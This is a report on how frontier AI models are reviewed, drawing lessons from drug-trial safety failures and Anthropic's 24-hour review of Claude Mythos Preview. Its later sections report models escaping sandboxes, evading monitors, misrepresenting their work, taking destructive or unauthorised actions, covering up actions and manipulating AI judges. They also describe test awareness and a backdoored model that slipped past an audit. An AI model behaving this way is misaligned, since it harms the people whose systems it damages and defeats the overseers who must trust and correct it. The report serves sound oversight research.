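METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI models can do, has started to check such reports from outside. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets the aim of producing the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk, across the whole industry, from losing control of frontier AI. During 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with different amounts of access:

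- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
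- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), in October Anthropic also began giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has.

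Like a data monitoring committee, the arrangement lets outsiders see confidential results while the work continues. But METR's finding about the early warning threshold came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. Careful review takes time, and a company can learn of such a finding before the public does, but a finding that a threshold may already have been crossed is much less useful after nearly four months.

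### Legal duties to update and report

Two sets of rules now require some continuing review of frontier models. One is the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they meet AI Act duties that have applied since August 2025. The other is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. METR lists both in a reference guide for laboratory staff, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

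| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews at fixed intervals | The company's risk framework every year, and its report on its most capable model every six months, with some exceptions | The framework every year, and a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Events that require an update | Reasons to think that the earlier case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
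| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Both go further than yearly renewal. California's quarterly summary is especially useful because it covers models the public has never seen. But companies send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services and need not publish it.

AI rules define incidents more narrowly than medical research rules do. Most of the incidents listed in SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophic harm that has already begun. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Kimi K3 got out of its sandbox and onto the internet during an evaluation, but did no direct harm. A Californian developer whose model did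 the same would probably not have to report it. A medical researcher would have to report an equivalent event, because it was unexpected and suggested a greater risk than previously known.

### How much changes between reviews

If a measure of capability doubles every T months, it is 2^(m/T) times as large after m months. For a yearly review, m is 12. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to estimate how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two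 hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time for the best model's horizon at 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, roughly tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how much it would grow between reviews.

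| Doubling time | Yearly review | Six-monthly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

With the unrounded doubling time of 196 days, the yearly increase is 3.6 times rather than 3.3. A board can also use these growth rates to work out how often to meet. To see a developer's models before their horizon has grown by half, it has to meet every four months at the slowest of these rates and about every two months at the fastest.

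The time a review takes also matters. METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its time horizon tests on a model. Over the 113 days between the July models and METR's November review, the frontier time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 on the long-run trend and 2 on the recent one. These are averages for the best models in the industry, and a single company's models improve in jumps. A fixed model's time horizon doesn't double, so the calculation applies more to a board that approves a company's research programme, in which one model replaces another, than to one that approves a particular model.

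The measure also doesn't support calling a model "eight times as capable", because the tasks are eight times as long and difficulty doesn't rise in proportion to length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can strictly say how much better one model is than another.

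Individual estimates are imprecise as well. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which is more than horizons grow in a year, even at the recent rate. The trend is more certain, because many of the errors affect every model in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A board can therefore more safely use the doubling time to schedule reviews than use one model's horizon to decide whether that model is dangerous.

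Even the trend may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. General benchmark scores, converted into time horizons, suggested that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times lower, and it had grown far more slowly since June than the forecasts implied. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and METR itself warns that its tasks are unusually tidy. But even if capability in real work doubled only once a year, a system would be twice as capable at each yearly review as it was at the last.

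That is reassuring about models replacing employees, but less so about misuse. Breaking into a computer is closer to a tidy benchmark task, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked and can try again. Some measures of hacking have grown much faster than the time horizon. Anthropic's measure of simulated theft from smart contracts grew so fast that it would increase twentyfold even between quarterly reviews. A board that worries about a particular harm should base its review interval on the measure closest to that harm.

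The tests used to measure capabilities are also reaching their limits. When METR published its estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its older set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Meeting more often won't help a board much if the score it receives each time is "above 16 hours".

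### Fixed dates and triggering events

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally in February and gave selected partners access in April, so a board that renewed its approval of Anthropic's work each January would have missed both steps. If the board had been required to review any model that did much better than its predecessor on a hacking test, it would have met again within weeks.

A review triggered by an event depends on someone noticing the event, recognizing what it means and reporting it. In the FIAU trials, doctors noticed the symptoms but misread them, and if Public Citizen was right, a company held back a case that would have been hard to misread. The people who have to report are usually the ones whose work a report would delay. Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable", just as OpenAI's managers decided that their testers' unease did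 not justify delaying GPT-4o. With a fixed review date, nobody needs to raise an alarm. The developer has to hand over its figures even if it thinks nothing has happened, and the board can look for a pattern that no one had reason to report.

If reporting triggers were so loose that every odd chatbot answer led to a report, a board would receive thousands a week and would soon spend only two minutes on each, as overworked boards once did with renewals. Cumulative totals help because members can read one table of rates instead of many separate incident reports.

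Both methods can miss gradual change, such as OpenAI's frequent updates to GPT-4o. Suppose each of ten updates raises some risky ability by 7%. No single update would look significant compared with the previous version, yet together they nearly double the ability. A yearly review would find the increase only at the end, and a trigger that compares each version with the last would never go off. To catch such change, the board would have to keep the version it originally approved, or at least its test results, and have the developer compare every update with that baseline.

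## Staged review: separate approval for each step

In staged review, work stops after each step until someone approves the next one, whereas continuing review lets work carry on until the next meeting or report. Drug companies have used staged review to test new medicines for decades.

### The phases of a drug trial

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators use the results to decide whether to license it. Doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug is licensed, because some are too rare to show up even in a trial of 3,000 people.

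Phase 1 is also divided into smaller steps. Researchers split the volunteers into groups called cohorts and give each cohort a higher dose than the last, after reviewing the earlier results. Later cohorts therefore benefit from the earlier cohorts' results, while the first has only laboratory and animal results to rely on.

### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated immune cells, hoping to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the British drug regulator approved the first human trial in January 2006, and a London ethics committee gave its final approval on 14 February. The starting dose looked cautious, at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals (Attarwala, *TGN1412*,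 2010).

On 13 March, researchers began infusing eight healthy men, one every ten minutes. Six received the drug, the first at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who took over the men's care, describe what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Five of the six men given the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

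Attarwala writes that the first man was already unwell when the sixth received the drug. The treating doctors' timings make this only just possible, because the earliest headache in any of the men came 50 minutes after the infusion. Either way, the ten-minute gaps between doses left almost no time to learn from the first man. Blood test results were not available while the men were getting worse, because the protocol required the samples to go to an outside laboratory.

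The ethics committee had read beforehand about cytokine release, a known risk of drugs of this kind, in which immune cells flood the body with inflammatory signals. The committee asked for an immunologist's opinion, and a reply on TeGenero's headed paper described the risk as low, though it "cannot be completely excluded". The committee also asked about the high payment to volunteers and about screening for HIV. But the Royal Statistical Society found that the committee did not question the plan to dose eight men within two hours.

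In the terms used earlier, the committee faced uncertainty rather than ignorance, because it knew the kind of harm but not the odds. A longer gap between volunteers would have protected most of them, even if every committee member had thought the reaction unlikely. Advance review could have required that gap, so the trial is evidence that the advance review was poor as well as an argument for staged review.

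Afterwards, experts on BBC radio stressed how rarely first human trials cause serious harm. At a meeting described in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, Jan de Hoon counted only 12 deaths in phase 1 trials worldwide over 50 years. Five were possibly due to the drug, a rate he put at one death per 500,000 volunteers. But most of that experience came from ordinary chemical drugs. The British regulator found that it had approved just 40 first human trials of antibodies since May 2004. Even if all 40 had gone well, the true rate of disasters could have been as high as 7%. The average risk of familiar products is a poor guide to the risk of the first of a new kind, and frontier developers have the same difficulty when they change how they train a model.

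### What dosing one person first changed

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff to draw lessons from the trial. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group recommended giving a high-risk drug to one person first and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* confirms that the final report kept this advice. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and to state how long the laboratory results would take.

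The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now expects researchers to begin each cohort with one person on the drug, sometimes alongside one on a placebo. They wait and review all the data on that person before dosing the others. Before starting the next cohort, they review the data from all earlier cohorts together, so that they consider any reaction that appeared after an earlier decision to raise the dose.

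If TeGenero's researchers had waited a day after the first infusion, one man would probably have gone into intensive care instead of six. The first man's risk would have been the same. A lower starting dose, better laboratory tests or faster treatment might have protected him. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that any trial with even a remote possibility of such a reaction take place only in a hospital with full specialist facilities.

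Dosing one person first works best against harms that are common and quick. Within hours, TGN1412 injured everyone who received it. A drug that injures one person in ten will leave the first volunteer unharmed nine times out of ten, and the researchers will then dose the rest. Waiting a day would not have revealed the harm from fialuridine, which took months to appear.

One trial of a malaria drug shows the method working. *Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity* reports that researchers had tested doses of up to 1,800 mg in eight cohorts, each with six people on the drug and two on a placebo. At 2,100 mg, they began with one person on the drug and one on a placebo. Several short-lived adverse events followed, and the safety committee decided not to enrol the other six people, five of whom would have received the drug under the usual split.

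A 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France, had no rule that an unexplained serious illness must stop the dosing. CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* describes how a volunteer went into hospital with stroke-like symptoms on the evening of the fifth day of dosing. Biotrial, the company running the trial, did not at first think that the drug could be responsible. At eight the next morning, without waiting for his test results, it gave five other volunteers their sixth dose. The man in hospital later died. According to The BMJ's *French drug trial had three major failings, says initial report*, the health minister also criticized the company for not telling the five what had happened, which would have given them a chance to withdraw.

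European regulators have learned from these failures one at a time. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records that they issued the first edition of the guideline after TGN1412 and revised it in 2017 after the death in Rennes.

### Staged review of AI studies

Several groups have proposed similar steps for AI, mostly in medicine. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sets out three. Researchers first explore existing data. They then run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but the clinicians treating them don't see the results. This lets researchers compare the predictions with what happened, without the risk that a wrong prediction will mislead a clinician. Clinicians use the model in patient care only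 in the third step.

Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, turn a similar sequence into separate decisions by an ethics board:

- In stage 1 the system learns from existing data, and nobody acts on its output.
- In stage 2 people test and rate the output, but it still may not influence any real decision.
- In stage 3 the output affects what happens to people, for instance which students receive extra help.

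The board approves one stage at a time. To move to the next stage, the researchers apply again with the evidence they have gathered. A project can go back a stage if they rebuild the system. At stage 3, the plan must state what the researchers will measure and how often, who will look at the results, which results will lead them to change, suspend or end the study, and how they will switch the system off.

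The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) draws on an earlier version of this scheme and calls the stages discovery, translation and deployment. It gives boards a list of questions for each stage. If a system keeps learning during a study, the board should agree with the researchers in advance on what would prompt a new review or a return to an earlier version. The University of Washington based its guidance largely on these two frameworks.

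WCG, a company that reviews research and helped write the MRCT Center's framework, has published an example in which a team wants to build a chatbot for adults with mild to moderate depression and anxiety. During discovery, the team trains the chatbot on recordings of therapy sessions, and no patients talk to it. During translation, clinicians evaluate its replies in scripted conversations. Real participants use it only at deployment, after staff have screened them for suicide risk. The chatbot then checks for crisis language and refers people to helplines.

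At discovery, the board can check whether the patients on the recordings agreed to this use. At translation, it can see how the chatbot answers scripted questions. It can't find out until deployment what people do after talking to the chatbot for several weeks. A member of WCG's audience asked whether the chatbot would challenge patients or just agree with them, and the panel replied that the case didn't specify its tone. A scripted test would reveal flattery only if somebody wrote a script to look for it, and OpenAI's testing had the same gap when it updated GPT-4o.

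The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested separate reviews when researchers collect data and before they publish. The second review would suit work that is dangerous mainly because others can copy it.

Boards have taken up the staged approach quickly. Eto and colleagues count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted their framework, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls it an "emerging gold standard". But the evidence for it is mostly feedback from reviewers who felt more confident after using it. Eto and colleagues criticize an earlier pilot study of extra AI questions for boards because it measured reviewers' attitudes and not whether participants were better protected, but the same criticism so far applies to their own framework.

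### What carries over to general-purpose models

The medical frameworks cover studies with human participants, so they would leave out most frontier training, as the existing rules do. Even if a board agreed to review a frontier model, parts of the frameworks' method would not suit it.

Eto and colleagues require researchers to name at the outset a "specific function, not general capability" for their system and a particular group of users. One of their examples is a program that marks the likely edges of a tumour on a scan, for surgeons planning an operation. A board can judge that program because it knows what a mistake would look like. A frontier developer could list uses that it intends to forbid, or ask for approval use by use, perhaps starting with programming and leaving medical advice until later. Either approach would limit what the developer offers without limiting what the model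 can do.

The frameworks also treat the early stages as fairly safe, because nobody acts on the output. This holds for the tumour program, which can't affect a patient until a surgeon looks at the screen. But an AI agent can act during a test, as Kimi K3 did when it left its sandbox. Silent trials are also harder to run on agents. If testers record an agent's commands without carrying them out, they learn its first move but not what it would have done next. To find that out, they have to build a simulated environment, and the agent may behave differently there.

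The ethics board's role ends when a system leaves research and goes into ordinary use, and other parts of the institution take over. Some of the harms from a frontier model first appear after this handover.

Much of the rest carries over. A board could approve one version of a model for one level of exposure and make the developer apply again for the next. It could also insist on Eto and colleagues' warning that success on old data does not show that a system works in real life. A developer whose model has passed scripted safety tests should be equally careful about saying that the public can use it safely.

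### Five gates for a frontier model

Staged review adapted to a frontier model might have five approval points. At each one, the reviewers would know something new, but the developer would have fewer easy ways to respond.

| Gate | What reviewers can newly learn | What the developer can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data, the planned size, results from smaller models and the developer's written forecasts | Almost everything, including security and whether to train the model at all |
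| At checkpoints during training | Which skills are developing faster than forecast | The remaining training data and practice tasks |
| Before internal deployment | What the model can do with tools, and how it behaves in a sandbox | Who may use it, which systems it can reach and how staff monitor it |
| Before limited release | What it did during real work inside the company, and what outside testers found | Its refusals and filters, and the choice of first customers |
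| Before general release | How people outside the company use and misuse it | The speed of the release, the limits on use and whether to publish the weights |

The gate before training is the best place to deal with private data and weak security, but a poor place to set the final safeguards, since nobody yet knows how strong they have to be. The board could approve only the training run and decide about internal use later. If it approved the whole project at this point, the other gates would be a formality.

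Checkpoints are probably the hardest place to run a gate. A half-trained model has not learned to follow instructions, so testers first have to give a copy of it some quick extra training. If the copy then scores badly on a hacking test, the model may lack the skill, or the extra training may have failed to bring it out. Pausing training also costs money because expensive computers stand idle, and three two-day pauses would add 6% to the length of a 100-day training run. A developer could avoid the pauses by continuing to train while the testers work on the copy, but this would be monitoring rather than a gate, because the model may pass the limit before they finish.

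Before internal deployment, the model is complete enough to test properly but has had little contact with people or real computer systems. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview at this point. A company could also grant access in stages, starting with 20 security staff on an isolated network, then adding 200 engineers, then the rest of its staff, as drug researchers raise a dose gradually.

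The last two gates add evidence from real customers, but they are useful only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer do so, and a board should therefore treat open release as a separate decision even when the model has been on sale for months.

In drug trials, the substance in phase 3 is usually the same as the one in phase 1, so the earlier evidence still applies. Developers keep training an AI model between gates, however, so some of what reviewers learned at one gate may be out of date by the next. Each gate would need at least a short repeat of the earlier tests on the version about to move forward.

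### The gate before public release comes too late

Company safety policies have tended to concentrate on the decision to release a model to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, named the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples and argued that they started too late. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, METR reasoned, because those products mostly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model could harm the public while it was still inside the company, and METR described three ways:

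- Thieves could steal the model's parameters and use them without any of the developer's safeguards.
- Employees could misuse the model, with nobody outside the company aware that it existed.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

A test just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened. The risk of theft is especially hard to end, because even if a company stops using a model and so ends the risks of using it, somebody can steal the parameters for as long as they exist. Pausing at a checkpoint therefore doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and good security has to be in place before training creates something worth stealing. METR wanted developers to forecast their models' capabilities and avoid building any model they couldn't handle. At a minimum, it said, they should test for dangerous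 capabilities before widespread internal use.

METR argued from what could happen and did not describe a case in which an unreleased model had harmed the public. The argument is stronger for more capable models, because more of their total risk comes before release. Someone who stole a weak chatbot would gain very little, but someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the public had heard of it, might have gained a powerful hacking tool.

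METR wanted to keep the later review as well. It called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", because a developer can still stop strangers from using its model for crime at that point. It also asked companies to protect employees who report that their company is breaking its own rules, and to publish how they decide whether to build larger models. Outsiders who don't know that a review step exists can't tell whether the company followed it.

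### Deciding the response in advance

Capability thresholds and stopping rules are meant to commit a developer to a response before anyone knows the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or halt. A stopping rule is a condition under which work must pause or end. Deciding in advance matters because a company that has already paid for a model, and perhaps promised it to customers, can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

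The European Medicines Agency calls for "unambiguous" stopping rules. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have severe ones. The protocol must say whether the stop is temporary or final. Researchers may restart without new approval only if their review meets conditions they wrote down beforehand. Otherwise they must apply for approval of a change. They may extend a review beyond its planned length if the protocol allows it, but they always need approval to shorten one.

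An AI developer could copy several of these features. The rule about severe reactions applies even if one volunteer has a heart problem and the other a rash, so nobody needs to have predicted the cause. A similar rule for AI would halt work whenever a model went outside its permitted limits in a way that could have hurt an outsider, whatever its goal. Another would halt work if any important test score exceeded the developer's written forecast by more than a set margin. Such rules can cover some dangers that the protocol doesn't name. The drug-trial rule also applies when the drug is only a possible cause of the reaction, so uncertainty favours stopping, whereas in Rennes it allowed dosing to continue.

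A threshold also has to account for chance. Suppose a board gives each model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and lets only the security team use a model that completes the attack a set number of times. The board could set that limit at one success or two. The table shows how often each limit would catch models of different ability.

| Model's true success rate | Caught if the limit is one success in ten | Caught if the limit is two successes in ten |
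|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | More than 99% | 99% |

With a limit of two successes in ten attempts, a test would miss a model that succeeds 30% of the time about once in seven tries. If the board is worried about a model that succeeds only 10% of the time, even a limit of one is too weak with ten attempts. With 30 attempts, that limit would detect such a model 96% of the time. The rule should state the number of attempts, because a developer that ran fewer would be less likely to reach the limit.

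Some thresholds don't depend on a score. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, that AI compresses two years of progress into one, requires people to judge how fast the work would have gone without AI. Reasonable people may disagree about that for months, so such a rule needs a named person to decide and a default if that person hasn't decided by a set date. A rule also does little to restrain a developer who can rewrite it the week before the test. A board could let the company tighten its limits freely but insist on approving any change that loosens them, as European drug regulators do with the length of a review.

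### How much several gates would catch

A gate stops a dangerous model only if the problem shows up in the evidence, somebody notices it, and the people in charge act. In a hypothetical case where the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, one gate stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of problems, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

Suppose there are three gates, and each independently has a 24% chance of catching a given problem. The problem gets past all three with probability 0.76³, or 44%, so together the gates stop 56% of such problems. But gates are rarely independent. If all three use the same tests, a problem that the tests can't reveal will get past all three. If the same people also read the results in the same way, they will miss the same things each time.

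| Arrangement | Problems stopped | Most that any number of such gates could stop |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 24% | – |
| Three gates, independent in every respect | 56% | 100% |
| Three gates with the same tests but different reviewers | 43% | 50% |
| Three gates with the same tests and the same reviewers | 30% | 30% |

Three review gates that repeat the same tests before the same reviewers are little better than one. They only give the people in charge more chances to act on a problem that the reviewers have already noticed. A new kind of test at the third gate could help a lot, whereas adding a fourth gate with the same tests would achieve almost nothing.

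The three chances also help sort the failures described so far. Fialuridine's damage appeared in earlier patients, but their doctors mistook it for the disease. In Rennes, people noticed the illness but did not act in time. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and the company launched it anyway. In the TGN1412 trial, the problem appeared within about an hour, but the other men had already been dosed by then because the protocol had no gate between the first man and the rest.

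Harder tests, more attempts and a small first release make a problem more likely to appear. Cumulative totals, outside experts and comparison with an old version make people more likely to notice it. Stopping rules and independent decision-makers make people more likely to act on it. In the invented example, raising the chance that a problem appears from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise the chance of all three happening at a single gate from 24% to 36%. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 would have the same effect. A perfect stopping rule would raise the total only to 30%, because action was already the most likely of the three. In a company that usually overrules its testers, the stopping rule would help more than the other reforms.

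Reviewers may lack the authority to act. According to the Royal Statistical Society, legal advice in 2006 confirmed that British ethics committees could not suspend a drug trial they had approved. Only the regulator could, so a worried committee had to write to it.

The model leaves out how reviewers respond to having more gates. Those at an early gate may be more willing to let a doubtful result through because they expect someone later to catch it. If that lowered the chance of action from 0.8 to 0.5 at each of three independent gates, the gates would together stop 39% of problems instead of 56%. In practice, the three chances would also differ from gate to gate. For example, a harm that appears only in wide use has almost no chance of appearing before internal deployment, however good the tests are.

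Gates also stop some harmless models. If each of five independent gates wrongly halted 5% of harmless models, 23% of those models would be halted at least once. The burden of a false alarm depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. A developer that can clear one in three days, under restart conditions the board has already approved, has much less reason to fight for looser limits than one that has to wait three months for the board's next meeting.

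## A 24-hour review before internal use: what it found and what it missed

In February 2026, Anthropic added a review before the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, the company kept the model out of the tools most staff would have used to access it while a team tested it. Anthropic later published an account of the review, including what the team had missed.

### Why the company added a gate

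Anthropic's staff could use earlier models as soon as tests run during training suggested they were ready. That included using them as agents in coding tools that can act on the company's own systems, where a badly behaved model could delete work or expose secrets. Because Mythos Preview was improving so much during training, Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage those systems.

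During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Staff who work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and security ran about a dozen kinds of test at the same time. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour;
- the same audit with the model's internal signs of suspecting a test suppressed;
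- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills;
- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down;
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

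The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block on internal use. The review could therefore have prevented that use, but the published account mentions nobody from outside the company among those who decided.

### What the reviewers found

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal its parameters or the keys, even under pressure. In one test, someone had given it malicious standing instructions, and it told the user about them instead of following them.

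Other results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan without leaving a readable trace. It sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic notes that the model's competence made these falsehoods harder to spot, though testers could still detect them.

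Staff began using the first early version on 24 February.

### What happened in internal use

A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test running on a server, and it ended everyone's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful. In others, it gained access to resources the company had deliberately withheld, or published internal technical material against the user's wishes.

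Anthropic searched records of internal use for such behaviour and published approximate rates:

| What the model did | How often the monitoring found it |
|---|---|
| Tried to get round a restriction in order to finish a task | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Started other agents with more freedom than the user probably intended | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Behaved in a clearly dishonest way | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions |
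| Put confidential information where outsiders could have reached it | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions |
| Clearly covered up something it had done | Fewer than 1 in a million coding transcripts |
| Tried to manipulate an AI model that was judging its work | Fewer than ten cases |

A completion is a single model output, and a transcript usually contains many of them, so the rates are not directly comparable. The rates are also upper limits only for behaviour that the monitoring recognized, so the true number of incidents could be higher.

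One of the most striking incidents happened in a test, when a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites the escape as a reckless or unauthorized action but doesn't mention that the user had requested it.

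The company is fairly confident that in all these cases the model was trying to finish its assigned task, by means that nobody wanted, and had no hidden goal. If so, the reviewers were right that the model was not disloyal, which was what they had checked most directly, and it caused trouble because it was too determined to finish the task.

### Why the review missed it

Anthropic concludes that the review did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only through monitored internal use. It gives several reasons:

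- With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.
- Keeping the model to a small group made the review safer, but a few testers could not try the variety of tasks that the whole staff would later give it.
- The worst incidents tended to happen during long tasks on computers connected to a network, and the AI model that runs the audit finds it hard to fake a long working session convincingly.
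- Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so the team would have needed a large number of conversations to see them.

The replay of real requests dealt with part of this, because nobody had to invent the tasks. But staff had written those requests for older models. Because Mythos Preview was more reliable, they gave it more access and checked on it less often. A review that replays old requests can therefore miss the risks of how people will use the new model.

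Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the company had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in training. An automated search of several hundred thousand training records found that in about 0.2% of episodes, the model gained extra access when something blocked it. At that rate, a tester who looked at 2,300 episodes would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. Some of the records may date from after the review, but the company says similar behaviour in training had already raised some concern when it let staff use the model. It could not tell whether a model that cheated in artificial exercises would do the same on real systems.

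### The arithmetic of rare events

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of trials, the chance that it does not occur in a given trial is 1 − r. The chance that it occurs in none of n independent trials is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

Anthropic's standard audit of a model consists of 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios. If each session counts as one trial, the chances are:

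| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.5% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 3 million |

The last column uses the rule that testers need about 3/r trials for a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour that occurs at rate r. By the same rule, if 2,300 trials show nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,300, or about 1 in 770. At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million completions a week would see the behaviour about 1,300 times a week.

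This is only an illustration. A session can contain dozens of separate conversations, and with ten in each, the audit would have 23,000 trials. Its chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would rise to 90%, but its chance of finding a one-in-a-million behaviour would still be only about 2%. Conversations in the same session are also similar, so testers would learn less from ten of them than from ten unrelated ones.

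More importantly, the published rates come from ordinary use, while auditors choose scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. If a scenario makes a 1-in-10,000 behaviour a hundred times more likely, a few hundred trials are enough to find it. But the scenario has to recreate whatever triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is a six-hour task with repeated obstacles and the auditors can't imitate one, the behaviour may never appear, however many short conversations they run.

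Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the audit. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit failed to identify the model as flawed, but the company's monitoring of actual use detected the bad behaviour when it occurred. Auditing had found most of the flawed models in earlier exercises of this kind, but it is weak against behaviour that depends on circumstances the auditors don't recreate.

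### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that recognizes tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use. Test results at any review stage would then overstate how well the model normally behaves.

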